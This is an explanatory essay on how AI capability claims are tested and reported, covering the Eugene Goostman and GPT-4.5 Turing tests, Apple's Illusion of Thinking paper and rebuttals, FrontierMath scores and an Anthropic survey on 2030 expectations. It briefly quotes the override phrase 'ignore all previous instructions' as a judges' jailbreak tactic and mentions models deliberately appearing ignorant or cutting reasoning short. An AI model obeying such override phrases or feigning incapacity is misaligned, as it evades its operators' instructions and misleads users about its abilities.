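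Five programs competed, and any of them could also have made the news by luck. Suppose that each would fool 25 percent of judges in the long run. Each then has about a 20 percent chance of fooling ten or more out of 30. If their results are independent, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.80⁵, or about two in three. Warwick and Shah mention similar tests in 2008 and 2012, so there had been earlier chances for a lucky result too. This doesn't show that Eugene was merely lucky, but five such programs would often have produced the same announcement.

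Critics mostly raised other objections. *No, the Turing Test has not been passed* (2014), a post on a Harvard blog, argues that a machine passes only if judges do no better than chance at identifying it, but Eugene's judges were right two-thirds of the time. A computer scientist who had served as a judge estimated that he had only four or five exchanges with each partner, because the five minutes covered both conversations and the system was slow. The post also objects to the persona, because any machine can pass with a good enough excuse for not answering. It recalls a joke by the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who claimed to have a program for imitating an autistic child that needed no computer, only an electric typewriter that hummed and never replied.

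In *My Conversation with “Eugene Goostman,” the Chatbot that’s All Over the News*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked the program how many legs a camel has. Eugene answered between two and four, "maybe, three", and gave the same answer for an ant. Warwick and Shah reply that chatting with a program you know to be a program is not a Turing test. They add that an Oxford philosopher and his students, who had published a paper saying the machines in the 2008 contest were easy to spot, had been right in only five of their nine tests. That is a fair warning about hindsight, but any judge at the Royal Society could have asked about the camel without knowing which partner was the machine.

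By the organizers' own rule, Eugene may not have been the first machine to pass. Techdirt's *No, A 'Supercomputer' Did NOT Pass The Turing Test* (2014) points out that Cleverbot had reportedly convinced 59 percent of judges three years earlier. The futurist Ray Kurzweil had a reason to accept Eugene's result, since he had bet $20,000, payable to charity, that a machine would pass. But when people around the world congratulated him, he replied that the congratulations were premature.

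Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London made a weaker objection. He argued that Eugene had not passed, partly because AI was still far from human level, which assumes that only a human-level AI could pass. Warwick and Shah reject that assumption. They write that a pass shows an ability to communicate and has nothing to do with human-level intelligence. Their position is sensible, but it means the result was much less exciting than the press release suggested.

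### How the news spread

Knight Science Journalism, an MIT program that reviewed science reporting, collected the coverage. NPR reported that the program had crossed "a technological and philosophical threshold", and the *Washington Post* announced that "A computer just passed the Turing Test in landmark trial". The Verge made the same claim, then added "allegedly" to its headline once the criticism began. The BBC headlined its article *Computer AI passes Turing test in 'world first'*, but wrote in the opening sentence that the program "is said to have passed". The Christian Science Monitor's *Computer program passes Turing test* accepted that the program had passed and asked whether it could really think.

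Skeptical articles appeared within days, including one in *The New Yorker* by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who thought the result mainly showed "the ease with which we can fool others". In the Knight Science Journalism review, Paul Raeburn suspected that many reporters secretly wanted a machine to pass because it made a better story. He may be right, but reporters also had little to check the claim against. The press release presented the 30 percent rule as the definition of the test, and the organizers didn't publish the results in a paper until 2015. The release also called Eugene a "supercomputer", which the university later corrected to "computer programme".

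Both the 30 percent rule and the claim that Eugene passed still appear in print despite the criticism. *Artificial Intelligence and Ophthalmology*, a medical article, tells doctors that a machine passes if it convinces its assessor at least 30 percent of the time, and that Eugene did so in 2014. Even *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, says Turing proposed that a machine might count as "thinking" if 30 percent of judges couldn't tell it from a human.

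The news attracted attention. Warwick and Shah report that Wikipedia's page on the Turing test had 71,578 views on June 9, 2014, about six times as many as the page on Leonardo DiCaprio. Page views don't show what these readers concluded. Some may have decided that computers could now think, which would have greatly overestimated a program that couldn't correctly say how many legs a camel has. Others may have read far enough to learn that the program had fooled ten people. A survey experiment with the *Post*'s story could measure how much such news changes what people think chatbots can do.

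### From GPT-4 to GPT-4.5

Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen, cognitive scientists who ran their experiments at the University of California San Diego, began testing language models in a public online game. A judge talked to one partner, either a person or a program, and said which it was. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (Jones and Bergen, 2023) reports on 4,730 of these games. Judges took GPT-4 for a human in 49.7 percent of games when it had the best set of instructions and in 6 percent when it had the worst. They took ELIZA for a human in 22 percent of games, and correctly identified real humans in only 66 percent.

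Jones and Bergen (2024) then ran a controlled version with 500 people, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*. Judges called GPT-4 human 54 percent of the time, ELIZA 22 percent and real people 67 percent. The title is too strong. Judges did no better than chance when their partner was GPT-4, but they called real people human significantly more often than GPT-4, so on average they could tell the two apart a little.

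These were two-party tests, in which a judge talks to one partner at a time, so the results depend on how suspicious the judges are. A judge who took every partner for a human would pass every program, and one who took every partner for a machine would fail the humans too. In a three-party test, the judge talks to a human and a machine at once and must pick one as the human, so general suspicion can't favor either one. The machine's win rate is the share of games in which the judge picks it. Three-party tests also seem harder for machines. In two earlier ones by other researchers, judges identified older language models more than 90 percent of the time.

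The study behind the 2025 announcement was a three-party test. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific. Each person played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human whom a judge was questioning. The judge typed to both partners on a split screen for up to five minutes. The software held back the machines' messages by about 0.3 seconds per character, plus some time for reading and thinking, so that they wouldn't answer suspiciously fast. This produced 1,023 games:

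| Machine | Win rate, students | Win rate, online | Win rate, all | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | 254 |
| Llama 3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 247 |
| Llama 3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% | 38% | 123 |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% | 36% | 141 |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 133 |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% | 21% | 125 |

The study included ELIZA to check whether the judges were paying attention. A win rate of 50 percent might mean that judges tried hard and couldn't tell the machine from the human, or that they clicked at random to finish sooner. Judges clicking at random would also have picked ELIZA as the human half the time. They picked it in only 23 percent of games, so most of them must have been paying some attention.

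A win rate well above 50 percent is stronger evidence than a rate close to it, because guessing can't produce it. Suppose that a share *g* of verdicts are random guesses, and that the other judges pick the machine with probability *m*. The win rate is then

*g*/2 + (1 − *g*) × *m*.

More guessing would move this number toward 50 percent but never past it. If a fifth of the verdicts on GPT-4.5 were guesses, judges who weren't guessing must have picked it as the human about 79 percent of the time to produce the overall 73 percent. The margin of error on that figure is between 5 and 6 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation either.

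The case for Llama is weaker. It passed among the students in the sense that its win rate of 45 percent was not significantly below 50 percent. But with 108 games, its true win rate among such students could easily have been 40 percent or less. A small experiment makes this kind of pass easier because it is less likely to detect a real difference.

A judge who reversed every verdict on GPT-4.5 would have been right 73 percent of the time, so the machine and the humans weren't strictly indistinguishable. Judges could tell them apart but were usually wrong about which was human. Jones and Bergen (2026) respond in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, the journal version of the study, that real people also differ in how human they seem, so one person might win most games against another.

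These results are much more reliable than those from the Royal Society contest. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and made the transcripts and data public. They chose the models and the persona in a preliminary study of seven models and five sets of instructions, then tested the best ones on new judges. Eugene's score, by contrast, came from the same contest that selected it as the winner.

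### Two teenagers

The persona that GPT-4.5 and Llama used resembled Eugene's. The instructions described a 19-year-old who is nerdy, introverted and interested in internet culture. They required most replies to be shorter than five words, with some slang, no apostrophes in contractions and no period at the end. The character was also not supposed to know a lot about the world, or pretend to.

GPT-4.5's use of a persona in 2025 may be easier to defend than Eugene Goostman's in 2014, partly because the two personas hid different things. Eugene's age and nationality excused a program that couldn't follow a simple question. GPT-4.5 could have answered nearly anything a stranger was likely to ask, and its persona stopped it from showing this. The judges in San Diego were also comparing GPT-4.5 with other students, many of them about 19 themselves, and still picked the machine as the human more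 often.

Without the persona, GPT-4.5's win rate fell by half, although it still had instructions to convince the judge that it was human. Jones and Bergen at first considered this a minor point, because ELIZA's replies also depended on what a human had written for it. They give it more weight in the 2026 version, where they argue that the models couldn't easily work out for themselves which behavior would seem human. They also suggest that the human players might have matched GPT-4.5 if someone had told them to act like an introverted 19-year-old who uses slang.

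The win rates are a poor guide to what the models can do. GPT-4o and ELIZA had almost the same win rate, although GPT-4o could write working code and summarize a contract, while ELIZA could only rearrange its user's sentences. Giving GPT-4.5 a persona doubled its win rate without making it more capable. Using these figures to estimate how many of 100 freelance projects each system could complete would give mostly wrong answers.

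### What the judges relied on

Judges rarely asked the kind of question Turing had imagined. They made small talk in 61 percent of games, asking about the other party's day or job, and asked about opinions, feelings or humor in half of them. They asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Some judges could explain their verdicts only as a feeling. Of all the reasons judges gave, 27 percent concerned style, such as a typo, and 23 percent concerned how the conversation flowed.

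The most successful judges typed something strange, such as nonsense words, or tried a "jailbreak", a command like "ignore all previous instructions" that is meant to override the operator's instructions to the model. Few judges tried either, and those who did may have been better judges in general, so copying them might not help. Questions about the weather or human experiences worked worst. In the two-party test of 2024, judges who asked about human experiences had been right 75 percent of the time. The tests are too different for a strict comparison, but Jones and Bergen plausibly suggest that such questions would fail because the models' training text is full of descriptions of being in love or feeling the wind on one's face.

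Judges' verdicts were among the most accurate when they reasoned that a partner was human because they "didn't know something that any AI should know". Turing had anticipated that ignorance could seem human, and described a machine that gets sums wrong on purpose.

Judges also relied on their beliefs about AI, which explains some of the wins by ELIZA, a program from the 1960s. Several judges thought it was the human because it seemed too rude or sarcastic to be an AI. They were presumably comparing it with ChatGPT, which is polite and eager to help. A machine can therefore win by behaving in ways that people don't expect of machines, so its win rate may change when their expectations do, even if the machine stays the same.

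Knowing about AI didn't help people much in telling machines from humans. In the 2023 public game, people who said they knew more about language models were somewhat better at spotting them, and people improved as they played more games. In the later experiments, Jones and Bergen found no consistent link between a judge's accuracy and knowledge of language models, use of chatbots, age or education. But self-rated knowledge is a crude measure, and few experts are likely to have taken part. People might still learn to do better with training and feedback.

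### Longer conversations

The typical five-minute game in the 2025 study had eight messages, or about four from each side. This is no more than the judge at the Royal Society had complained about in Eugene's chats, so the same objection applies to GPT-4.5's.

The journal version therefore includes a third experiment, in which 205 people from Prolific played 396 games of 15 minutes each. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so the researchers used GPT-5 with the same persona. GPT-5 had a win rate of 59 percent, Llama 56 percent and ELIZA 17 percent. The typical conversation had 22 messages. In 2015 Warwick and Shah wrote that it would be extremely difficult for a program of that time to fool a judge for 20 minutes.

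Longer games may still help judges a little. Among participants from Prolific, Llama's win rate was 65 percent in the short games and 56 percent in the long ones, and ELIZA's fell from 27 to 17 percent. Chance could explain either drop. GPT-5's lower score can't be compared directly with GPT-4.5's, because both the model and the length of the game changed. GPT-5's lead over its human competitors was barely statistically significant, so the safest reading is that judges couldn't pick out the human, rather than that they preferred the machine. Jones and Bergen suggest testing games of an hour or more, recruiting experts, and paying judges for correct answers.

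### Imitation and intelligence

The experiments show that a language model with suitable instructions can pass for a human stranger in a short text chat. This finding is relevant to scams and fake accounts. Outside an experiment, people don't usually suspect that they're talking to a machine, so they may be easier to fool than the judges were.

People have argued for much longer about whether it also shows intelligence. Turing defended the test by arguing that people already judge one another this way. In an oral exam, a teacher asks why the poet wrote "a summer's day" and whether "a winter's day" would have done as well, and good answers persuade the teacher that the student understands the poem. Turing argued that anyone who rejects the same answers from a machine because nobody can know what happens inside it should have the same doubts about other people.

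The philosopher Ned Block objected in 1981 that a machine could pass the test with no intelligence. He imagined a machine that looks up its replies in an enormous table, which holds a sensible reply for every possible conversation. This is much like the database that many Americans imagine inside a chatbot. According to the OECS entry, some theorists reply that no such machine could exist. A rough calculation shows why: if a judge had only 1,000 possible things to type at each of 11 turns, as in a 15-minute game, the table would need 1,000¹¹ entries, or 10³³. A real machine that holds such conversations has to work out its replies in some other way. This argument doesn't fully answer Block, whose point was that behavior alone can't prove intelligence, but it makes behavior better evidence of intelligence in practice.

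A more practical objection is that judges are easily impressed. Jones and Bergen concede part of this, since almost a quarter of verdicts favored ELIZA. But they argue that superficial tricks can't fully explain the models' success, because a model has to seem more human than a real person who is also trying to convince the judge. That argument fails if judges mostly reward superficial features such as slang and missing punctuation, because a model that is good at both can beat a person who isn't trying to use them. Still, following instructions to write this way while discussing anything a judge brings up takes considerable skill with language, more than Eugene had.

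Turing's defense also depends on what judges ask. His oral exam is convincing because the teacher keeps probing, but most judges in San Diego and on Prolific made small talk about the day. A defender of the test could therefore accept the results and still deny that they show much intelligence, because the judges hardly tested for it. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how human a machine seems, and that in 1950 intelligence was the most obvious obstacle to seeming human.

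Turing's other forecast, about public opinion, has only partly come true. The people CNTI interviewed spoke of chatbots "thinking". But anyone who says publicly that machines think can still expect to be contradicted, often by people who build or study them.

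## A claim that models cannot reason: Apple's paper of June 2025

A claim that AI has failed a test needs the same checks as a claim that it has passed one. In June 2025, six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which many readers took as proof that AI models can't reason. The researchers tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out their working at length before they answer.

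The researchers used puzzles because models may have seen the questions in ordinary mathematics tests during training. On one American school competition, people did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but the models did worse, possibly because the 2024 questions had leaked into their training text. Puzzles also let researchers raise the difficulty one step at a time while keeping the rules the same.

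### The four puzzles

| Puzzle | Task | Size *n* | Shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of disks to another peg, one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one | Disks | 2ⁿ − 1 moves |
| Checker Jumping | Swap the red and blue checkers in a line that has one empty space | Checkers of each color | (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves |
| River Crossing | Ferry actors and their agents over a river, never leaving an actor with a rival agent unless the actor's own agent is there | Pairs | 11 crossings for 3 pairs |
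| Blocks World | Restack blocks in a given order | Blocks | Grows roughly in line with *n* |

The number of moves grows fastest in the Tower of Hanoi. To move *n* disks, a player has to move the *n* − 1 smaller ones aside, move the largest, and move the smaller ones back on top of it. If M(*n*) is the minimum number of moves, then M(1) = 1 and M(*n*) = 2 × M(*n* − 1) + 1, which gives M(*n*) = 2ⁿ − 1. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

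The researchers ran each model 25 times at each size, and a simulator checked every move. A single illegal move made the attempt a failure. They tested five reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and compared DeepSeek-R1 and Claude with counterparts that answer without first writing out long reasoning.

The results depended on the size of the puzzle. On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. On medium ones, the longer working helped the reasoning models do better. On large ones, both kinds scored zero or close to it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, was nearly perfect with five disks and almost always failed with eight.

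Shojaee and colleagues call this drop a "complete accuracy collapse". They also found that as the models approached it, they wrote out less of their reasoning, although they had plenty of their token allowance left. Including a method for solving the puzzle in the instructions didn't help. The length of a solution alone couldn't explain the failures, because Claude could make about 100 correct moves in the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi but went wrong by the fourth or fifth move of a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers suspect that the web contains fewer worked examples of River Crossing.

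### Why accuracy can fall so suddenly

A sudden collapse looks like a sign that the model never understood the puzzle. But a model that makes rare, random slips would also collapse, because each extra disk doubles the number of chances to slip. If it makes each move correctly with probability *p*, it completes *L* moves with probability *p*ᴸ:

| Disks | Moves | Tokens needed to list them | Success if 99% of moves are right | Success if 99.9% are right |
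|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 70 | 93% | 99% |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 73% | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.003% | 36% |
| 13 | 8,191 | 81,910 | Almost 0 | 0.03% |

So a steep drop is weak evidence about reasoning. Utsho, Ameen and colleagues (2026) assume in *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* that a model that truly reasons would get worse gradually, but their paper includes this formula, which predicts a sharp collapse for anyone who makes occasional mistakes.

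Random slips at a constant rate don't fully explain Apple's results, because errors per move were more frequent in the larger puzzles. If Claude solved the five-disk puzzle 95 percent of the time, the same error rate per move would let it solve the eight-disk puzzle about 66 percent of the time. Its actual score on the eight-disk puzzle was near zero, and models typically made their first mistake around the 40th or 50th of the 255 moves.

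### The objections and what survived them

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply to the paper, objected among other things that the token limit was too low for the models to give full answers. At about ten tokens per move, listing the moves for a 13-disk Tower of Hanoi exceeds the 64,000 tokens that Apple allowed. Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this objection and dropped towers of more than 12 disks from a revised version. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that most models failed well before the limit. He argues that they were cutting their answers short, and quotes an output that breaks off "to avoid making this too long".

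Lawrence Chan, a researcher at the AI testing organization METR, saw something similar when he reran the puzzle for *Beware general claims about generalizable reasoning*. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that the task needed too many tokens, gave the correct general method, and then printed a wrong list of moves without working through them. This would explain why the models wrote out less reasoning for the largest towers. Chan considers it good judgment not to work through every move, since a person faced with 1,023 of them would also rather write a program.

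Other researchers tested whether the length of the answers alone explained the failures. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, and it still failed consistently once the puzzle had about eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025), no Tower of Hanoi answer reached the 30,000-token limit, so that limit can't have caused the failures. The collapse on this puzzle therefore seems real for models of that period, even if some also stopped early.

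The objection to River Crossing was more damaging. Apple's boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. Shojaee and colleagues had therefore marked models wrong for failing to solve impossible puzzles. They left these cases out of the revised paper, though they describe the problem as a change in "puzzle dynamics" and never plainly say that the puzzles were impossible. They reply that the models had mostly collapsed by three pairs, which is solvable.

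When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested Gemini on only solvable versions of the puzzle, it solved most of them, including one with 100 pairs and a boat for four. That version takes 197 crossings, but the method is easy. Two pairs cross, one pair rows back, and they repeat this until everyone is over, so no actor is ever separated from their agent. Gemini had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences work. The size of a puzzle is therefore a poor measure of its difficulty.

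A third objection is that the scoring gives a model that makes 1,022 correct moves and one mistake the same zero as a model that writes nonsense. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of moves, and reports very high accuracy, though from only a few trials. Shojaee and colleagues answer that such programs probably appear in the training text, so reproducing one doesn't show that a model understands the puzzle. They compare this to a student wanting to use software in an exam on integration. Reproducing a textbook program and failing to list 1,023 moves without a mistake are both weak evidence about whether a model can reason.

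Apple's finding that models don't benefit from being given a method is also less surprising than it sounds. For the Tower of Hanoi, the instructions did contain the standard method. For Checker Jumping, the instructions were to search for a solution by trying every possible move and backtracking from dead ends, which can take far more steps by hand than the solution itself.

Pushkin and Abbé (2026) ran a better test in *LEAD*, a paper from Apple and the Swiss university EPFL. They gave models the winning strategy for both puzzles. When asked for one move at a time in Checker Jumping, the models got most moves right almost every time, but at larger sizes they got a few particular moves wrong more than half the time. These moves mostly differed from model to model, which suggests that no single barrier stopped them all. When the researchers had the small model o4-mini look several moves ahead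 and compare its predictions, it could solve the puzzle with 13 checkers of each color, which takes 195 moves. The models in the original paper had collapsed at around 24 moves.

The Tower of Hanoi gave way even more completely. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used a language model to solve the 20-disk version, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They asked for one move per request and repeated each request until one answer led the others by *k* votes. If a model is right with probability *p*, and all its mistakes are the same, the correct answer wins with probability

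*p*ᵏ / (*p*ᵏ + (1 − *p*)ᵏ).

For a model that gets 99 percent of moves right, a lead of four votes cuts the error rate from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 96 million. The chance of finishing all 20 disks without a mistake rises from practically zero to about 99 percent. The result shows that a few hundred moves was not a permanent limit for systems built on language models, though it doesn't show that a model could organize the task alone, because people had decided in advance how to divide it up.

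Newer models without such help do better than the ones Apple tested but show the same pattern. Utsho and colleagues gave six models nine kinds of puzzle, including three of Apple's. GPT-5 Pro solved about 80 percent of the puzzles, but average success across the models dropped sharply at the higher levels. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 failed all five hard versions of at least nine logic puzzles. For six of those nine, it used fewer tokens on the hard versions than on the normal ones. Most of these puzzles only require filling in a grid, so the need to print a long list can't be the reason.

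The paper's narrow findings have held up fairly well. Models working alone make mistakes in long, exact procedures, and they often write out less reasoning when a problem is too hard for them. The largest River Crossing puzzles were worthless as evidence, and the paper's suggestion that models face a fundamental barrier to reasoning has little support.

### From the paper to the headlines

In their conclusion, Shojaee and colleagues wrote that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". They also warned that their puzzles cover only "a narrow slice of reasoning tasks". Press coverage often dropped both qualifications. PPC Land stated the possibility as fact in its headline, *Apple study exposes fundamental limits in AI reasoning models through puzzle tests*. ITPro called the paper "a huge blow for the 'reasoning' crowd". Dataconomy went furthest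 with *Apple's quiet AI lab reveals how large models fake thinking* (2025), although the paper had found that writing out long reasoning helped models on puzzles of medium complexity.

The researchers share some of the blame, because a reporter who copied the stronger wording they used before revising the paper was quoting accurately. They called the models' thinking an illusion in their title, and according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Did Apple researchers overstate “The Illusion of Thinking” in reasoning models* (2025), they first described accuracy as "collapsing to zero". They changed this to "near-zero" in the revised paper. On Apple's website, Shojaee and colleagues raise "crucial questions" about the models' "true reasoning capabilities", but the revised abstract leaves out "crucial" and "true".

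Some coverage was more careful. Tech Brew's *Apple caused an industry stir with paper challenging reasoning models* (2025) said that models can reason "up to a point" and mentioned the rebuttals. The programmer Simon Willison was not very impressed by the paper. In *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* (2025), he described it as a more thorough example of the trick questions that people were already using to expose models' failings.

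Gary Marcus, who had criticized the claims for Eugene Goostman in 2014, was keen to report this failure in a *Guardian* column headlined "When billion-dollar AIs break down over puzzles a child can do". The models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three disks, as a child can. With ten disks, a child who made one move every second would need 17 minutes without a single slip. Marcus argues more seriously that artificial general intelligence should be able to carry out such a procedure reliably, as ordinary software does. That is a reasonable standard for a machine, but most people would fail it too, so failing it can't show that someone is unable to reason.

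People who disliked the paper were no more careful than those who liked it. The Decoder reports that Lawsen meant his reply as a joke and let the AI model Claude Opus write most of it. An early version listed "C. Opus" as the first author. The reply went viral as a serious refutation, and Shin (2025) had to publish a correction after a journal club discussed it as the work of Anthropic researchers. According to Kellogg (2025), in *Claude’s rebuttal to Apple’s recent paper went viral*, Lawsen had thought the satire was obvious, but a researcher told him that real conference submissions were often about as good.

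In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus dismissed the reply as "an error-ridden joke". The reply did contain errors, including a wrong formula for the number of tokens, but its point about the impossible river crossings was correct, regardless of who wrote it or why. Pushkin and Abbé later cited the reply as ordinary evidence that models can write the program.

### Why a belief based on a failure goes out of date

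Suppose the nurse from earlier sections read in June 2025 that AI can't reason through hard problems. She might expect it to do badly on FrontierMath Tier 4, research-level mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. In July 2025 she would have been right, because the best model solved about 5 percent of them.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro then scored 13 percent, and its *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports 38 percent for GPT-5.4 Pro. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 percent on a revised version of the tier, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds up to 98. If the nurse had correctly estimated 5 percent in July 2025 and never changed her estimate, it would have been almost 93 points too low fourteen months later.

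OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems, so its models could have learned those answers. A model that knew only those 28 would score 58 percent. GPT-5.4 Pro did better on the problems OpenAI hadn't seen, solving 55 percent of them and 25 percent of the others, although Epoch AI notes that the difference could be due to chance.

This refutes the broader belief that many readers took from the headlines, but not Apple's narrower findings. Epoch AI lets models run code and search the web, while Apple allowed neither, and a model could solve research problems and still lose its place in a list of 1,023 moves.

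Beliefs based on failures are especially likely to go out of date. Once a system has done something, people know that AI can do it, and later systems usually can too. A failure shows only that certain systems, with certain tools and instructions, didn't succeed at the time. Publishing it also gives developers a target. Chan traces claims about the fundamental limits of neural networks back to the 1960s, when Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that a network with a single layer can't compute a simple logical function called XOR. Networks with more layers can compute it. Chan argues that anyone who claims a lasting limit should offer a mathematical proof or a strong trend, and explain why researchers won't find a way around it, but Apple's paper did neither.

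High scores can mislead people into overestimating what models can do. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9 percent on ARC-AGI-3, an interactive reasoning benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) reports that the model scored only 62.7 percent with the benchmark's standard software. Which figure is fairer depends on how much help from surrounding software should count, and a similar question arises with Apple's puzzles.

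Mathematics problems with definite answers are also unusually easy to grade. Freelance work is harder to grade because a client may want changes, leave out half the requirements or dislike the result for reasons that no program can check. Someone who inferred from the mathematics score that AI could do almost any office job would overestimate it, as the results on the Remote Labor Index show.

### Does news of failures make people less worried?

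People on both sides of the debate tend to assume that stories like the one about Apple's paper make the public think AI is less capable and worry about it less. This is only an assumption, since the coverage can't show what readers came to believe.

The first half of the assumption is plausible, since the parents who saw the chatbot Dewey make bizarre errors were less willing to choose it. But they were judging one product by its own answers, not reading that a model had failed a puzzle with eight disks. Many readers had probably never heard of reasoning models, so they may not have had an estimate of the models' abilities to lower.

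The second half is more doubtful. A *Wall Street Journal* headline that summer, "Why Superintelligent AI Isn't Taking Over Anytime Soon", could well reassure someone who fears a superhuman machine. The same news could alarm a patient whose hospital has just started using AI, because an unreliable system can do harm too. In the study by Tully and colleagues, people who knew less about AI rated it as less capable and were more afraid of its effect on humanity.

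## What the public and the staff of an AI company expect by 2030

In August 2026, Anthropic asked 10,980 US adults and 1,334 of its own employees mostly the same questions about AI. The two groups rated AI's current abilities similarly, but the employees expected it to be able to do far more by 2030 than the public did.

Morning Consult, a polling company, surveyed the adults online, and Anthropic polled its staff itself. 박정환 (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, a Korean summary of the study, describes the questions about capability. Respondents saw eight tasks, from writing an everyday email to making a Nobel-level scientific discovery. They judged when AI would be able to do each one as well as a skilled professional, whether or not any company would use it. Half of the adults answered for 2027 and half for 2030, while all the employees answered for 2030. Sacher and colleagues report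 these main results:

| Measure | US adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Think AI will be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Share of their own work that AI could do by 2030 (average) | 28% | 75% |
| Expect that AI could do at least 80% of their own work by 2030 | 5% | Over half |
| Say a task takes a quarter of the time or less with AI | 26% | 59% |
| US economic growth in 2030 implied by their answers (median) | 5.4% | 17.1% |

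The second and third rows cover only adults with jobs, and the fourth only those who use AI at work.

Sacher and colleagues calculated the growth rates in the last row from each person's survey answers, using an economic model that Anthropic had published in September. In the model's scenario without AI, US output would rise from about $31.0 trillion in January 2026 to $33.6 trillion four years later, or 2 percent a year (Brown, 2026, *How AI might reshape the economy*). An economy growing at 5.4 percent a year doubles in about 13 years, and one growing at 17.1 percent doubles in less than four and a half. So the typical American's answers also imply a boom, though a much smaller one. In a separate October poll of over 7,300 US adults, people expected AI to make the economy grow but not to add jobs (Berkowitz, 2026, *Americans expect a jobless AI boom*).

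The public's 39 percent excludes adults who answered "don't know", who made up between 12 and 21 percent of the sample, depending on the question. If they were counted as not expecting a Nobel-level discovery, the figure would fall to between 31 and 34 percent. The staff couldn't answer "don't know", though they could skip a question. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the same questions in late September, the figure had risen to 44 percent, which was the largest change on any question and is unlikely to be due to chance. GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on FrontierMath came out that month, but most of the respondents had probably never heard of the benchmark.

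### A shared view of jobs

Two people can disagree about AI and unemployment because they expect AI to be differently capable, or because they expect employers to do different things with the same AI. Sacher and colleagues tried to separate these reasons. In both groups, people who thought AI would do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. If *s* is the share of a person's work that AI could do and *u* is the unemployment rate that person expects, the link is roughly a line,

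*u* = *a* + *b* × *s*,

and *b* was almost the same for the public and the staff. Suppose *b* were 0.1, a number chosen only for illustration. Moving from the public's average of 28 percent to the staff's 75 percent would then raise expected unemployment by 4.7 points in either group.

Sacher and colleagues conclude that the two groups differ in their experience of what AI can do, but don't seem to hold different theories of the labor market. CTB with Zhou Zhou (2026) make the same point in *How AI Is Reshaping Work*.

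The similar slopes support the first half of that conclusion much better than the second. They suggest that both groups reason alike once they have a view of AI's abilities, but they can't show why the staff expect so much more of it. Even the first half is uncertain, because people who find AI impressive or alarming may answer both questions with high numbers without any theory of how one leads to the other.

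### Does experience explain the gap?

Anthropic's employees see more of AI than other people do. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents were logging six hours for every hour that employees worked. CTB with Zhou Zhou add that the agents spent 80 percent of their time waiting for a human to reply, so if the six hours include the waiting, the agents worked for only a little over one of them. Even so, non-technical employees would have needed half of their working week to read everything their agents wrote. Those employees each used AI for coding twice a month in August 2025 and 90 times a month in May 2026. In late 2025, only about 6 percent of Americans used AI every day both at work and at home.

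But the two groups mostly agree about what AI can do today, and if this experience explained the gap, one would expect them to disagree about that first. Agreement may have been easy on some of the eight tasks, since few people would doubt that a chatbot can write a decent email. It could also be that seeing AI improve matters more than knowing what it can do now. An employee who has watched the tools get better every few months can extrapolate from that trend, while someone who tried a free chatbot last year and found it useful hasn't seen a trend.

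Other surveys give mixed evidence on whether contact with AI moves people toward the staff's expectations. In Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026), over 35 percent of the people surveyed about their use of AI predicted that it would be able to do most of their work within a year. They don't work for Anthropic, so high expectations aren't confined to its staff. But when Anthropic surveyed the general public in late 2025, 54 percent of people who used AI at work every day worried about job losses, compared with 70 percent of those who never used it at work. If contact with AI had this effect, daily users should expect more automation and, given the link that Sacher and colleagues found, more unemployment. However, daily users may worry less because they feel that their own jobs are safe rather than because they expect fewer job losses.

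### Shares, selection and the mix of jobs

The staff also have a financial stake in AI's success. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion. Many of its employees presumably own shares, which will be worth more if AI turns out to be as capable as they expect. Someone who thinks that AI will soon make Nobel-level discoveries is also more likely to apply to Anthropic than someone who thinks it will stall, so the staff may have held these expectations before they saw any of the company's tools.

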